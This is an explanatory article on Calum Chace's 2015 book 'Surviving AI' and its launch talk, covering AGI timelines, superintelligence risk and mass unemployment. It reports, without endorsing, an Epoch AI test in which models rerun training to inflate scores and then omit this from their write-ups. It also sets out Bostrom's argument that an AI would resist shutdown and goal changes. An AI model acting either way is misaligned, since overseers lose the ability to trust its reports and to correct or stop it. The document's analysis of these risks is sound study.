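# Calum Chace's 2015 talk at Google on "Surviving AI"

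## The 2015 event, the book and the terms they use

On 15 September 2015, the English writer Calum Chace gave a talk at Google's London Campus to launch *Surviving AI: The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, his introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. In the book, Chace argues that during this century automation may leave most people unable to earn a living by working, and machines may later surpass human intelligence. He thought that either change could go very well or very badly, and that people still had time to influence the outcome.

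### The launch

Google hosted the evening at the Campus, a space it ran for entrepreneurs in Bonhill Street. Chace wrote afterwards that the company had lent its conference room and that David Wood, chair of London Futurists, had done most of the organising. London Futurists is a discussion group for people interested in where technology is heading. Chace had sat on one of its online panels that February, for a debate on superhuman AI, announced in IEET's *Terminator or Transcendence?* (2015). Kenneth Cukier, then data editor of *The Economist*, chaired the launch.

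Entry was free for anyone who registered. In the public notice, Meetup's *Surviving AI*, the organisers pitched the evening to entrepreneurs and technologists, arguing that AI would probably change almost every kind of business. Doors were to open at 6.15, and Cukier was to welcome the audience at 6.30. Chace was to speak for half an hour from 6.45, then Cukier would interview him for another half hour, and the audience would ask questions for the last 45 minutes, until 8.30. Chace reported a "great turnout" and a lively discussion, but gave no attendance figure.

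Chace's note on the launch ends with a link to a video, so somebody filmed it. That fits the group's habits. In *How AI is influencing our future*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2015) points readers to a YouTube recording of the talk she gave to about 100 London Futurists that spring. The recording of the launch is harder to trace. On the page where Chace lists his talks on video, the only item from September 2015 is "Julia's Day", which shares its name with a scene in the book about a woman and her digital assistant. The page has no entry for Talks at Google, the company's series of filmed lectures, and no transcript of the launch has turned up.

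The evidence for what Chace thought that month therefore comes from his published writing. The book had come out seven weeks earlier, and *Two Singularities* (Chace, 2015), an article of 3 September, set out the book's main claims in a few paragraphs. He probably made similar arguments in the talk, but the arguments and their wording can be safely attributed only to the book and the article.

### The author and the book

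Chace retired in 2012 to write, after thirty years in business as a marketer, strategy consultant and chief executive, according to the short biography in *Calum Chace on Surviving AI* (Danaylov, 2016). He was already interested in AI. He told Cocking in *Can we survive AI?* that science fiction had persuaded him that intelligent machines were inevitable but millennia away, until he read the American inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1999. Kurzweil expected them far sooner and seemed to Chace to ignore the dangers. Chace wrote a novel on the same theme, *Pandora's Brain*, before *Surviving AI*.

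The book has nine chapters in four parts. A reader who posts as giobel summarised the first half chapter by chapter in a set of online notes, also titled *Surviving AI*. Part One covers narrow AI, the kind used in smartphones, supermarkets and search engines. It includes a short history of the field and ends with three worries about the near future: start-ups that disrupt whole industries, weapons that choose their own targets, and mass unemployment. Part Two discusses whether and when anyone can build artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Part Three covers superintelligence. Part Four covers how to make it safe, which Chace calls Friendly AI, the older name for an advanced AI whose goals and conduct are reliably good for humans.

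The placement of unemployment in Part One fits Chace's view that machines could take most jobs without any of them being a general intelligence. He expected this to happen well before superintelligence. His predictions about unemployment and superintelligence can therefore fail separately. Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible still has to answer the argument about work, and the objection that new jobs will always replace old ones doesn't address superintelligence.

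Goodreads gives 29 July 2015 as the date *Surviving AI* was first published. The publisher, Three Cs, appears to be Chace's own imprint, since the email address on his blog that year used the same name. A four-and-a-half-hour audiobook followed in the autumn. A second edition came out in 2018 and a third, for Kindle and audio only, in 2020. According to his Paris Fintech Forum speaker profile, Chace also combined updated versions of the book and its successor, *The Economic Singularity*, in a single volume. Quotations from *Surviving AI* therefore do not always come from the text as it stood at the launch.

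### Reception

Most of the praise in circulation for the book comes from endorsements that Chace and his publisher gathered and chose. Chace prints fourteen of them on his website, including those of Cukier, who chaired the launch, and Wood, who organised it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh are also on the list. Tallinn had co-founded two organisations concerned with catastrophic risks, and Ó hÉigeartaigh directed one of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. These readers were well informed, but several already wanted the public to take the subject seriously. They mostly commend the book's clarity and balance. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called it "a great starting-point into the literature", and John Danaher, of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thought it filled a gap between academic theory and the pronouncements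 of celebrities in the press.

In his endorsement, Cukier called Chace "a prescient messenger", but he later questioned the predictions. In *A defence of human uniqueness against AI encroachment, with Kenn Cukier*, an episode of the London Futurists podcast that Chace and Wood later presented, he argued that general intelligence may be beyond machines and that some important jobs will stay out of their reach.

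Ordinary readers liked the book, with reservations. About 600 have rated it on Goodreads, averaging roughly 3.9 out of 5, and two thirds gave it four or five stars. The ratings span a decade and several editions, and at least two reviewers had received free copies. Reviewers complain fairly consistently that the book is short and lacks depth, that much of it is speculative, and that it has no index or formal bibliography. One objected that Chace considers only AI built deliberately, although a mind might emerge by accident from connected systems, and that he allows for little between a very good future and a very bad one. The second objection is substantive, and Chace confirmed his view in an interview with Sophie Roell that November, *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*, where he said that middling outcomes seemed to him less likely than extreme ones.

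Independent reviews by specialists are scarcer. *Review of Surviving AI by Calum Chace*, on the website How to Learn Machine Learning, praises the book's range and recommends it to beginners, but does not test its arguments. A Goodreads reader who read the 2015 text in January 2026 found it "a bit dated, but not too much", and would recommend it only as an introduction, which is what Chace said he set out to write.

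### Narrow AI, general intelligence and superintelligence

Chace first defines intelligence as the ability to acquire information and use it to achieve a goal. He also quotes a definition by the researchers Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg (a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind), which measures intelligence by how well an agent can reach its goals across many different settings. Both definitions concern what a system can do, and neither requires it to have feelings, understand things as people do, or be morally good. One Goodreads reviewer disliked this and wanted to reserve the word "intelligence" for cleverness used to help others. Chace's usage suits his purpose better because it leaves open whether a highly intelligent machine would treat people well, which a definition should not settle.

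*Narrow AI* is a system that performs one kind of task and cannot carry its skill over to others. A chess computer that beats every grandmaster is narrow because it can do nothing else. Chace also gives the example of a machine that has learned snakes and ladders and must forget it to learn Ludo, which Derek Sivers copied into the notes on sive.rs' *Surviving AI* page in March 2019. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A neural network, the type of program Chace means, stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its simulated neurons. Training on a second game adjusts the same connections and overwrites what the network learned about the first. A child who learns a second board game remembers the rules of the first and applies general lessons from it, such as taking turns and counting squares. The snakes and ladders example may have been added to the book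 later, since giobel's notes on the early text do not include it.

Narrowness in this sense refers to how far a skill extends, and a narrow system can still learn flexibly. Chace was impressed by a 2013 DeepMind program that learned video games purely from rewards for playing well, without being told the rules, and he credited it with true general learning ability. The same design could learn many different games, but each trained copy played only the one it had practised.

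*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is in Chace's words an AI that "can carry out any cognitive function that a human can". A machine that lacked even one ordinary human cognitive ability would therefore not qualify. This leaves a wide gap between narrow AI and AGI, and Chace has no name for a system in between, such as one that handles hundreds of different tasks but fails at a few. The large language models of the 2020s, which write, translate and program with one set of learned connections, fall into that gap.

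Chace also requires an AGI to have volition, meaning that it can reflect on its goals and decide whether to change them, whereas a narrow system does what its makers tell it to do. He was less settled on consciousness. According to giobel, he wrote that an AGI would probably need to be self-aware, but a few months later he told Roell that consciousness was possible but not necessary. A machine could conceivably match people at every mental task without ever questioning a goal, so evidence that AI systems have become more capable is not yet evidence that they have acquired wills of their own.

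*Superintelligence* is an intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Pocket calculators and chess programs surpassed people long ago, which Chace took as a sign that human intelligence is not an upper limit, but they do not count as superintelligence because each is better at only one skill. Here he left open whether such an intelligence would be conscious. He thought it logically possible for a mind to solve every kind of problem better than people do without being aware of doing so.

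In the *Two Singularities* article, Chace gives the most common definition of the *technological singularity* as the moment when the first AGI becomes a superintelligence and begins to change the world at a scale and speed that "un-augmented humans cannot comprehend". The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite, as gravity does at the centre of a black hole in the standard equations. Chace's comparison rests instead on a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing, because his argument requires only a point beyond which people cannot forecast. The definition assumes that the passage from AGI to superintelligence is quick enough to count as a moment. If it took fifty years, it would be hard to say when the singularity had happened.

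Chace knew that the term "singularity" had become associated with a belief that technology would magically solve everything, and that satirists called it "rapture for nerds". He kept it because he thought it conveyed how large the change might be. He also extended it to the economy, using *economic singularity* to mean the point at which automation leaves so many people unemployable that the existing economic system no longer works.

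### The public debate of 2014 and 2015

Chace told Roell that for years people's eyes had glazed over when he talked about AI, because they took it for Hollywood nonsense. He credited the change to *Superintelligence*, a long and technical book published in 2014 by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which argued that a machine far more capable than people could destroy them without bearing them ill will. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates also spoke out in public, and Chace said all three had read advance copies of the book. His explanation depends on this, because giobel's notes date Hawking's warning to April 2014, a few months before the book went on sale.

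Their warnings also differed in strength. In clips that the World Science Festival used in a programme on robots, Hawking says that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Gates says only that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human goals, and Musk that nobody knows what will happen once something is much more intelligent than a person. Chace complained that journalists had reduced these warnings to prophecies of doom and put a picture of the Terminator on nearly every article. Films added to this impression. ITIF, a Washington think tank, held a debate on the question in June 2015. Its *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015) counted three films with digital villains in that year alone, and noted that critics regarded the fears as "hyperbolic nonsense".

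Some of those critics were AI researchers. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Thomas Dietterich (2015) objected that a nuclear chain reaction is not an accurate picture of AI's risks. In that comparison, enough clever software in one place sets off a runaway growth of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Chace quotes in the book, thought the worriers had confused real progress in one part of AI with the far larger task of building a machine with feelings and a will. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Baidu and Facebook, took a similar view. Chace called this "a backlash against the backlash" and thought it had made the discussion more nuanced.

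Not all AI researchers dismissed the warnings. The Huffington Post's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* reported that by that summer more than 6,000 people, including leading AI researchers, had signed an open letter on the importance of making AI robust and beneficial, and that Musk had funded an accompanying programme of research grants. But the letter contained little that a sceptic would reject, so a researcher could sign it and still agree with Brooks that a machine with a will of its own was a very long way off.

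The book's launch that September happened to coincide with a week of BBC programmes on machine intelligence, and Chace gave fifteen interviews to the BBC's radio and television stations.

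## The argument that superintelligence is possible and dangerous

Chace's book asks three questions about AGI, which Sivers copied down: whether anyone can build one, when, and whether it will be safe. His answers amount to an argument with four premises:

1. People can build an AGI.
2. They may well do so this century.
3. An AGI would lead to a superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence would not be safe by default, so it could do enormous harm unless its makers took care to prevent it.

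The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance that all four are true at about 41%.

Chace took the forecasts of when AGI might arrive from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and his account of the danger draws heavily on the same book. His main contribution was to explain the subject to general readers, using everyday comparisons and discussing the philosophers who doubt that a machine could have a mind.

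### Whether people can build an AGI

Chace's answer was "probably, as long as we don't go extinct first". His main evidence was the human brain, which he called an existence proof because it is a general intelligence made of very common materials. Evolution produced it slowly and without a goal, and Chace thought scientists were far more efficient because they work towards one.

The brain shows that matter can support general intelligence, but not that computer chips can, or that human engineers are clever enough to make them do so. Chace partly answers this objection with a comparison to flight. People tried for ages to fly by copying birds, and succeeded only with machines that work differently. They still don't fully understand how birds fly. Engineers might likewise build an AGI without understanding the brain, although the comparison doesn't indicate how hard that would be.

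He described three ways of doing it, which giobel summarised. One is whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. Researchers would have to scan the brain, find a computer powerful enough to run the copy, and build a working model from the scan. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons, each with perhaps a thousand connections. By then scientists had a complete wiring diagram only for a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons. In November 2014 a team used that diagram to control a small Lego robot, which behaved like a worm without any other programming. Chace expected the modelling to be the hardest part. Nobody knew how much detail the model needed, and a nearly correct copy might behave nothing like the original. A wiring diagram also leaves out how the brain's activity changes over time.

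Another way is to build on narrow AI, perhaps by combining thousands of systems that learn from data. Chace said that such a system needed millions of pictures to recognise a lion, while a person needs only a few. But he added that some veteran researchers were optimistic, including Geoffrey Hinton, who thought a machine might have common sense within ten years. The third way is to build a machine from a complete theory of the mind, which Chace thought was very far off. In the decade since, work that grew out of narrow AI has gone much further than the other two approaches.

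Some philosophers and scientists argue that no machine could ever be conscious. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols and passes back the ones the rulebook prescribes, and the people outside think they are dealing with a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that a computer could hold a conversation in the same way, without understanding any of it. The best-known reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and would still understand nothing.

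Chace can avoid this dispute because he defines AGI by what a machine can do. A machine that outperformed people at every mental task would be just as powerful even if it understood nothing in Searle's sense. Searle's argument would count against AGI only if an AGI had to be conscious, a view that Chace soon dropped.

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that brains do not run the same kind of algorithms as computers. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he later proposed that consciousness comes from quantum events in microtubules, tiny components of cells. Chace replied that most physicists and neuroscientists find this implausible, and he cited Max Tegmark's objection that the events would be too small and quick to affect whole neurons. Penrose's claim is potentially more damaging than Searle's, because a process that no computer can copy might limit what computers can do as well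 as what they can feel. But brains are physical objects, so if they use a quantum effect, engineers could in principle build a device that uses it too.

### When it might arrive

In his September 2015 article, Chace wrote that superintelligence was probably decades away but "quite likely this century". The book gives estimates for AGI that he took from Bostrom: a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

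They come from a survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe in full. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to four groups of experts and asked each person to name the years by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The dates in Chace's book are medians, so half of those who gave a year for the 50% mark chose one before 2040 and half a later one. The groups differed considerably:

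| Group | Replies | Year of 50% chance (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI (median) | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Two conferences on AGI and its impacts | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
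| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

People at the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, and they were the most committed to the idea of AGI and expected it soonest. Without them, the middle date would have been nearer 2050. The medians also leave out anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did for the 90% mark. Counting them would probably push that date beyond 2075. The survey question concerned a machine that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard than Chace's definition of AGI, which requires every cognitive function a human has.

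Larger surveys have followed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI could do any piece of work better and more cheaply than people, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about an AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

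The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the panel put at 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. The panel had to forecast a much more capable machine than the one behind Bostrom's 2040 date, so the two dates are not directly comparable. All these surveys are compatible with Chace's cautious claim that AGI may come this century, but none shows that it will.

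Meanwhile AI has improved quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in 2026. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage tasks of 3.4 hours at a stricter standard, 80% success. A model had already reached nearly that level, 3 hours and 6 minutes, before the survey closed. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were warning that the abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. That month Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported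 that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027.

Long software tasks are only one kind of mental work, and a 50% success rate is well below what an employer would expect. Chace linked the date of AGI to computing power, which had been growing exponentially, but he knew that such growth rarely lasts. He also cited Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who thought AGI would depend on new ideas that might be a few decades away. Extrapolating a trend can't predict when such ideas will arrive.

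### From AGI to superintelligence

Chace thought machines could surpass people generally, partly because human thinking has well-known flaws. People miss obvious things when their attention is elsewhere, cling to the first number they hear and look for evidence that supports what they already believe. A machine with the same abilities and fewer of these flaws would reason better than any person.

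He also expected machines to think faster. According to Sivers, Chace compared signals in the brain, which travel at about 100 metres per second, with signals in a computer, which travel at about 200 million metres per second:

200,000,000 ÷ 100 = 2,000,000

He concluded that an emulated brain could run two million times faster than a human one. At that speed, it would do a year of human thinking in about 16 seconds. Bostrom had made a similar comparison in *Superintelligence*.

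The calculation compares signal speeds, but the time a thought takes depends on how many steps must happen in sequence and how long each step lasts. A signal's travel time also depends on distance. At 100 metres per second, a signal crosses 10 centimetres of brain in a thousandth of a second. In a computer that fills a hall 100 metres long, a signal crosses the hall in half a millionth of a second. The computer's signal moves two million times faster, but because it has farther to go, it arrives only 2,000 times sooner.

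Signal travel is also only part of each step. In the brain, chemicals must cross the gap between neurons, which Chace noted is much slower than the electrical part. Leaving this out makes the brain seem faster than it is, so it doesn't weaken his case. But at each step a computer must fetch data from memory and calculate what every simulated neuron does next, so fast signals allow fast thought only if the computer can do this work quickly enough. Chace estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second. A computer with that capacity could emulate a brain at normal human speed. To run two million times faster, it would need 2 × 10²⁴ operations per second, the capacity of two million such computers that never had to wait for one another.

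The more common argument for a rapid rise to superintelligence is that an AGI could do AI research and help to design a better AI, which could design a still better one, and so on. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested part of this idea for the research group Epoch AI. They gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on AI chips and told them to invent a better way of training a language model further after its initial training. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method, and neither could go online.

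Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% over equal running times. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, still could not fully match its result. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, though they found that models were improving exceptionally fast. They tested only one discovery, but AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies, and objected that most tests use narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

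AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol ran the later training of another model from fairly vague instructions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

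If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress depends on better algorithms and on more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power matter equally:

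rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, and Cotra estimates that researchers would have to do everything roughly ten times faster to double the pace of progress. The same formula suggests that researchers two million times faster would make discoveries about 1,400 times faster, although nobody has tested it near such extremes.

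Cotra nevertheless thinks these gains could produce further gains, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The engineer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), disagrees in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*. He argues that physical work limits the pace: a cargo boat from China takes three weeks and a chip takes three months to make, regardless of the customer's intelligence. His objection is stronger against sudden changes in the physical world than against better software running on existing chips.

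The experts whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave a median estimate of a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI, and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited authors among them gave 5% and 50%. The evidence since then makes a fast transition easier to imagine, but it does not support the sudden leap in Chace's definition of the technological singularity.

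### Whether it would be dangerous

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, places almost no limit on its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which an agent can use for any purpose. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

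Sivers's notes on Chace's book include a more hopeful view: "Intelligence brings enlightenment and enlightenment brings benevolence." On this view, a machine that understood the world well enough would also understand what is right and act on it. Bostrom replies that knowing what is good may not be enough to make an agent want it. Even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning without being able to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man's preference is odd and perhaps irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly around it.

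This argument about what is possible gives people a good reason not to rely on intelligence to make a machine kind, but it doesn't show that a real superintelligence would be unkind. Bostrom thought it would probably be technically easier to build a machine whose goal was to calculate digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. That looks less obvious now that developers train models on vast amounts of human writing. Models learn a great deal from it about what people value, though they could learn this without sharing those values.

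Bostrom then argues that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, which he calls instrumental convergence. A machine whose goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers. It would calculate none if people switched it off, and fewer if they gave it another goal. So it would have reasons to gather resources, protect itself and resist changes to its goals. People would be in its way, since they use resources and might try to stop it. Even a modest goal might not prevent this, because a machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count. According to Sivers, the book compares humanity facing an internet-connected superintelligence to the Amish facing the US Army.

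Bostrom admits that these reasons depend on circumstances. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks advanced technology or has rivals as powerful as itself. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow goes further. He uses decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, to analyze an agent whose desires are picked at random, and finds no better than even odds that it would choose to promote its own survival or gather resources. But resources are useful mainly because they keep later options open, so the result depends heavily on whether the agent in the model can use what it gathers in later choices.

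Brooks objected that a machine with feelings and a will was still far off, which was reasonable in 2015. The objection does not apply to Bostrom's argument, because his pi-calculating machine needs only a goal and the ability to plan. It applies better to Chace, who thought an AGI would be able to reflect on its goals and change them. That ability would also make the outcome less predictable, since the AGI might give up a harmful goal or a good one that its makers had given it. Bostrom expects that an intelligent agent will usually protect its final goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting them.

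Andrew Ng said that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. As an argument about priorities, this makes sense if superintelligence is very far off and people could prepare for it quickly once it was near. Leading AI companies now say that they are building automated AI researchers, so superintelligence looks much closer than it did when Ng made the remark. Bostrom's argument is also about a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal, which it could do without turning evil.

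The Epoch AI test gives a small example of models doing something their users did not want. When the two models failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Transcripts show that both identified that this would falsely inflate their results, but their write-ups played it down or left it out. Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. A capable system can therefore identify a problem with its own conduct and carry on, which counts against the idea that understanding automatically brings good behaviour. The test does not show that a superintelligence would seize resources or harm anyone, because the models were far from superintelligent and their shortcut may simply reflect training that rewarded high scores.

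The experts in Bostrom's survey were less gloomy than his argument might suggest. On average, they gave a 52% chance that human-level AI would be good or extremely good for humanity in the long run, and a 31% chance that it would be bad or extremely bad. They put the combined chance of an extremely good or extremely bad outcome at only 42%, leaving 58% for the milder outcomes that Chace thought less likely.

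## The economic singularity and the argument for mass unemployment

According to giobel's notes, *Surviving AI* defines the economic singularity as the point at which an AI can do a majority of jobs "more effectively, efficiently or economically" than a person. In his September 2015 article, Chace used the term for a larger change, the point at which people would need "an entirely new form of economy". He was not convinced that capitalism would keep serving people well once machines did most of the work, and he thought even a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not be enough.

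The book's definition concerns what machines can do, while the article's concerns how society must respond. To get from the first to the second, Chace needed the further claim that people will find no paid work once machines can do their jobs better, and he made that claim too. ADP's *Preparing for Economic Singularity* (2018), a guide for finance managers, quotes the book as saying that AI "renders most of us unemployed, and indeed unemployable".

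A mid-2026 discussion paper on Chace's website, *the economic singularity discussion paper and questions*, defines the singularity more strictly than he did earlier, as the moment when machines can do every task a person might do for money, and do it cheaper, better and faster. Chace says he coined the term, but Zhou (2026), in *The Economic Singularity*, credits it to the American political scientist Steven Hill.

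Chace predicted that most people would lose their jobs and never find others, which is a much larger change than ordinary technological unemployment. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it, and he called this a temporary phase of maladjustment. For example, a weaver might lose her job to a power loom and find new work a year later, while the economic system carries on as before.

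In 2015 Chace thought this was not happening yet, "or at least, not much", but would happen within three decades, by about 2045. In a Forbes article ten years later, Chace (2025) called 2040 "a very reasonable possibility". The heads of the leading AI companies had suggested it would happen this decade, which he thought was too soon because human inertia slows automation.

### Why better machines need not end paid work

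Economists have a standard reason to doubt that people become unemployable as soon as machines outperform them. It is called comparative advantage, and it applies even if the machines are better at everything. Suppose that a firm needs contracts drafted and letters answered, and that in one hour a machine or a person can do either of the following:

| | Contracts | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 |
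| Person | 1 | 5 |

The machine is a hundred times better than a person at drafting contracts and ten times better at answering letters, but it can't do both in the same hour. If it answers letters while ten people draft contracts, the firm gets 50 letters and 10 contracts. If they swap tasks, the firm gets 50 letters and 100 contracts. So the firm gains by employing the people, although each is worse than the machine at both tasks.

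What they can earn depends on the price of machine time:

highest hourly wage = price of a machine-hour × (person's output ÷ machine's output)

If a machine-hour costs £100, a firm would pay a person up to £10 an hour (£100 × 5/50) to answer letters. If manufacturers build so many machines that an hour costs £5, the most it would pay falls to 50p. The ratios in the table haven't changed, so the person still has a comparative advantage in letters, but nobody can live on that wage. Contracts and letters also get cheaper, but housing and food may not, particularly if machines compete with people for land and energy. And if recruiting and supervising someone costs more than 50p an hour, or the law sets a higher minimum wage, the firm won't hire anyone.

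Both cases satisfy the definition in *Surviving AI*, since the machine is more effective at both jobs. But people keep their jobs at £10 an hour in one case and paid work mostly disappears in the other, so the definition does not imply that the economic system must change. The 2026 definition comes closer, because it requires machines to be cheaper at every task. That excludes the case where people keep their jobs, because at £100 an hour the machine's time costs £2 per letter, and a person who accepts £9 an hour does it for £1.80.

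Chace often uses horses as an example. By his figures, 22 million horses worked in the United States in 1915, and the country has two million today. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage at something, but the work no longer covered the cost of keeping them. David Wood, who organised the 2015 launch, gives a human example in his essay *Disbelieve?* (2024): groups of workers still wash cars by hand for poor pay, although machines can do it. Wood accepts that some tasks may stay with people, but sees no guarantee that there will be many of them or that they will provide a decent income.

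### The three premises of 2016

Chace set the argument out most fully in his next book, *The Economic Singularity*. It rests on three premises, which the economist Robin Hanson quoted in a review on his blog:

1. Machines can in principle do the mental and manual tasks that make up people's jobs.
2. Machines are approaching or overtaking people's ability to handle images and ordinary language.
3. Machine intelligence is improving exponentially, and will go on improving very fast even if the rate slows a little.

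From these, Chace concluded that mass unemployment within a few decades is "at least possible". This is much weaker than the book's main claim that most people will be unable to work for money within a few decades.

The premise about images and language matters because most people in rich countries work in services. In *The Economic Singularity*, an article announcing the book, Chace (2016) argued that most of them rely on recognising things, understanding speech and using language to earn a living. Machines could already classify faces better than people, and he expected speech and language to follow, as they largely have. He also considered the reply that people will always contribute creativity and empathy. He answered that most jobs need little exceptional creativity and that machines can imitate empathy well enough for many purposes, citing Paro, a robotic baby seal that many patients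 adore.

Economists also expect people to move into new kinds of work. Chace replied that 90% of working Americans were doing jobs that already existed in 1900, so past automation had not created hosts of new occupations. Research by David Autor and others seems to contradict this. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, cites it in a Platformer interview, *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, saying that over 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1945. The two figures can both be right if jobs are counted differently, for example if one count treats "website designer" as a new occupation and the other includes it under "designer".

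Chace's figure may not help him anyway. If nine in ten people still work in old occupations after a century of mechanisation, those occupations took in most of the workers whom machines displaced, and the economy needed few new occupations to keep people employed. His better argument is that machines could also do the new jobs. Economists accuse people who fear automation of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. Chace accepts that the amount of work will grow, but argues that it won't necessarily be done by people.

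### Hanson's objections

Hanson agreed that machines would one day do most jobs, but he thought it would take many decades and probably centuries. In 2019 he still expected it to take at least a century, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He asked why Chace's premises could not have been true for centuries already. Technology has long been improving exponentially, and people have been slowly approaching full automation.

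The word "exponential" gives no date by itself. It means that the time needed to double stays the same, and that time could be short or long:

years needed = doubling time × log₂(gap)

If machines must become a thousand times better to take most jobs, they need about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That takes 15 years if their abilities double every 18 months, and 100 years if they double every ten years. A reader who commented on Hanson's review made the same point with the American stock market, which has grown exponentially for more than a century at less than 10% a year. At 10%, a thousandfold rise takes about 73 years.

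The length of the software tasks that models could handle in METR's tests grew about 1,440-fold between 2022 and 2026, or ten and a half doublings in four years. Hanson's comparison with centuries of slow progress looks weak for this kind of work. But nobody knows how far models are from doing a whole job, or whether task length is the right way to measure that.

Hanson also argued that exponential progress can displace workers at a steady rate. If each doubling of machine ability lets machines do another 2% of jobs, people have time to move to other work even as ability grows explosively. Chace's argument depends on many jobs requiring roughly the same level of ability, so that machines become able to do them at about the same time. Common sense might be such a threshold, which is partly why Chace and Hanson argued about it.

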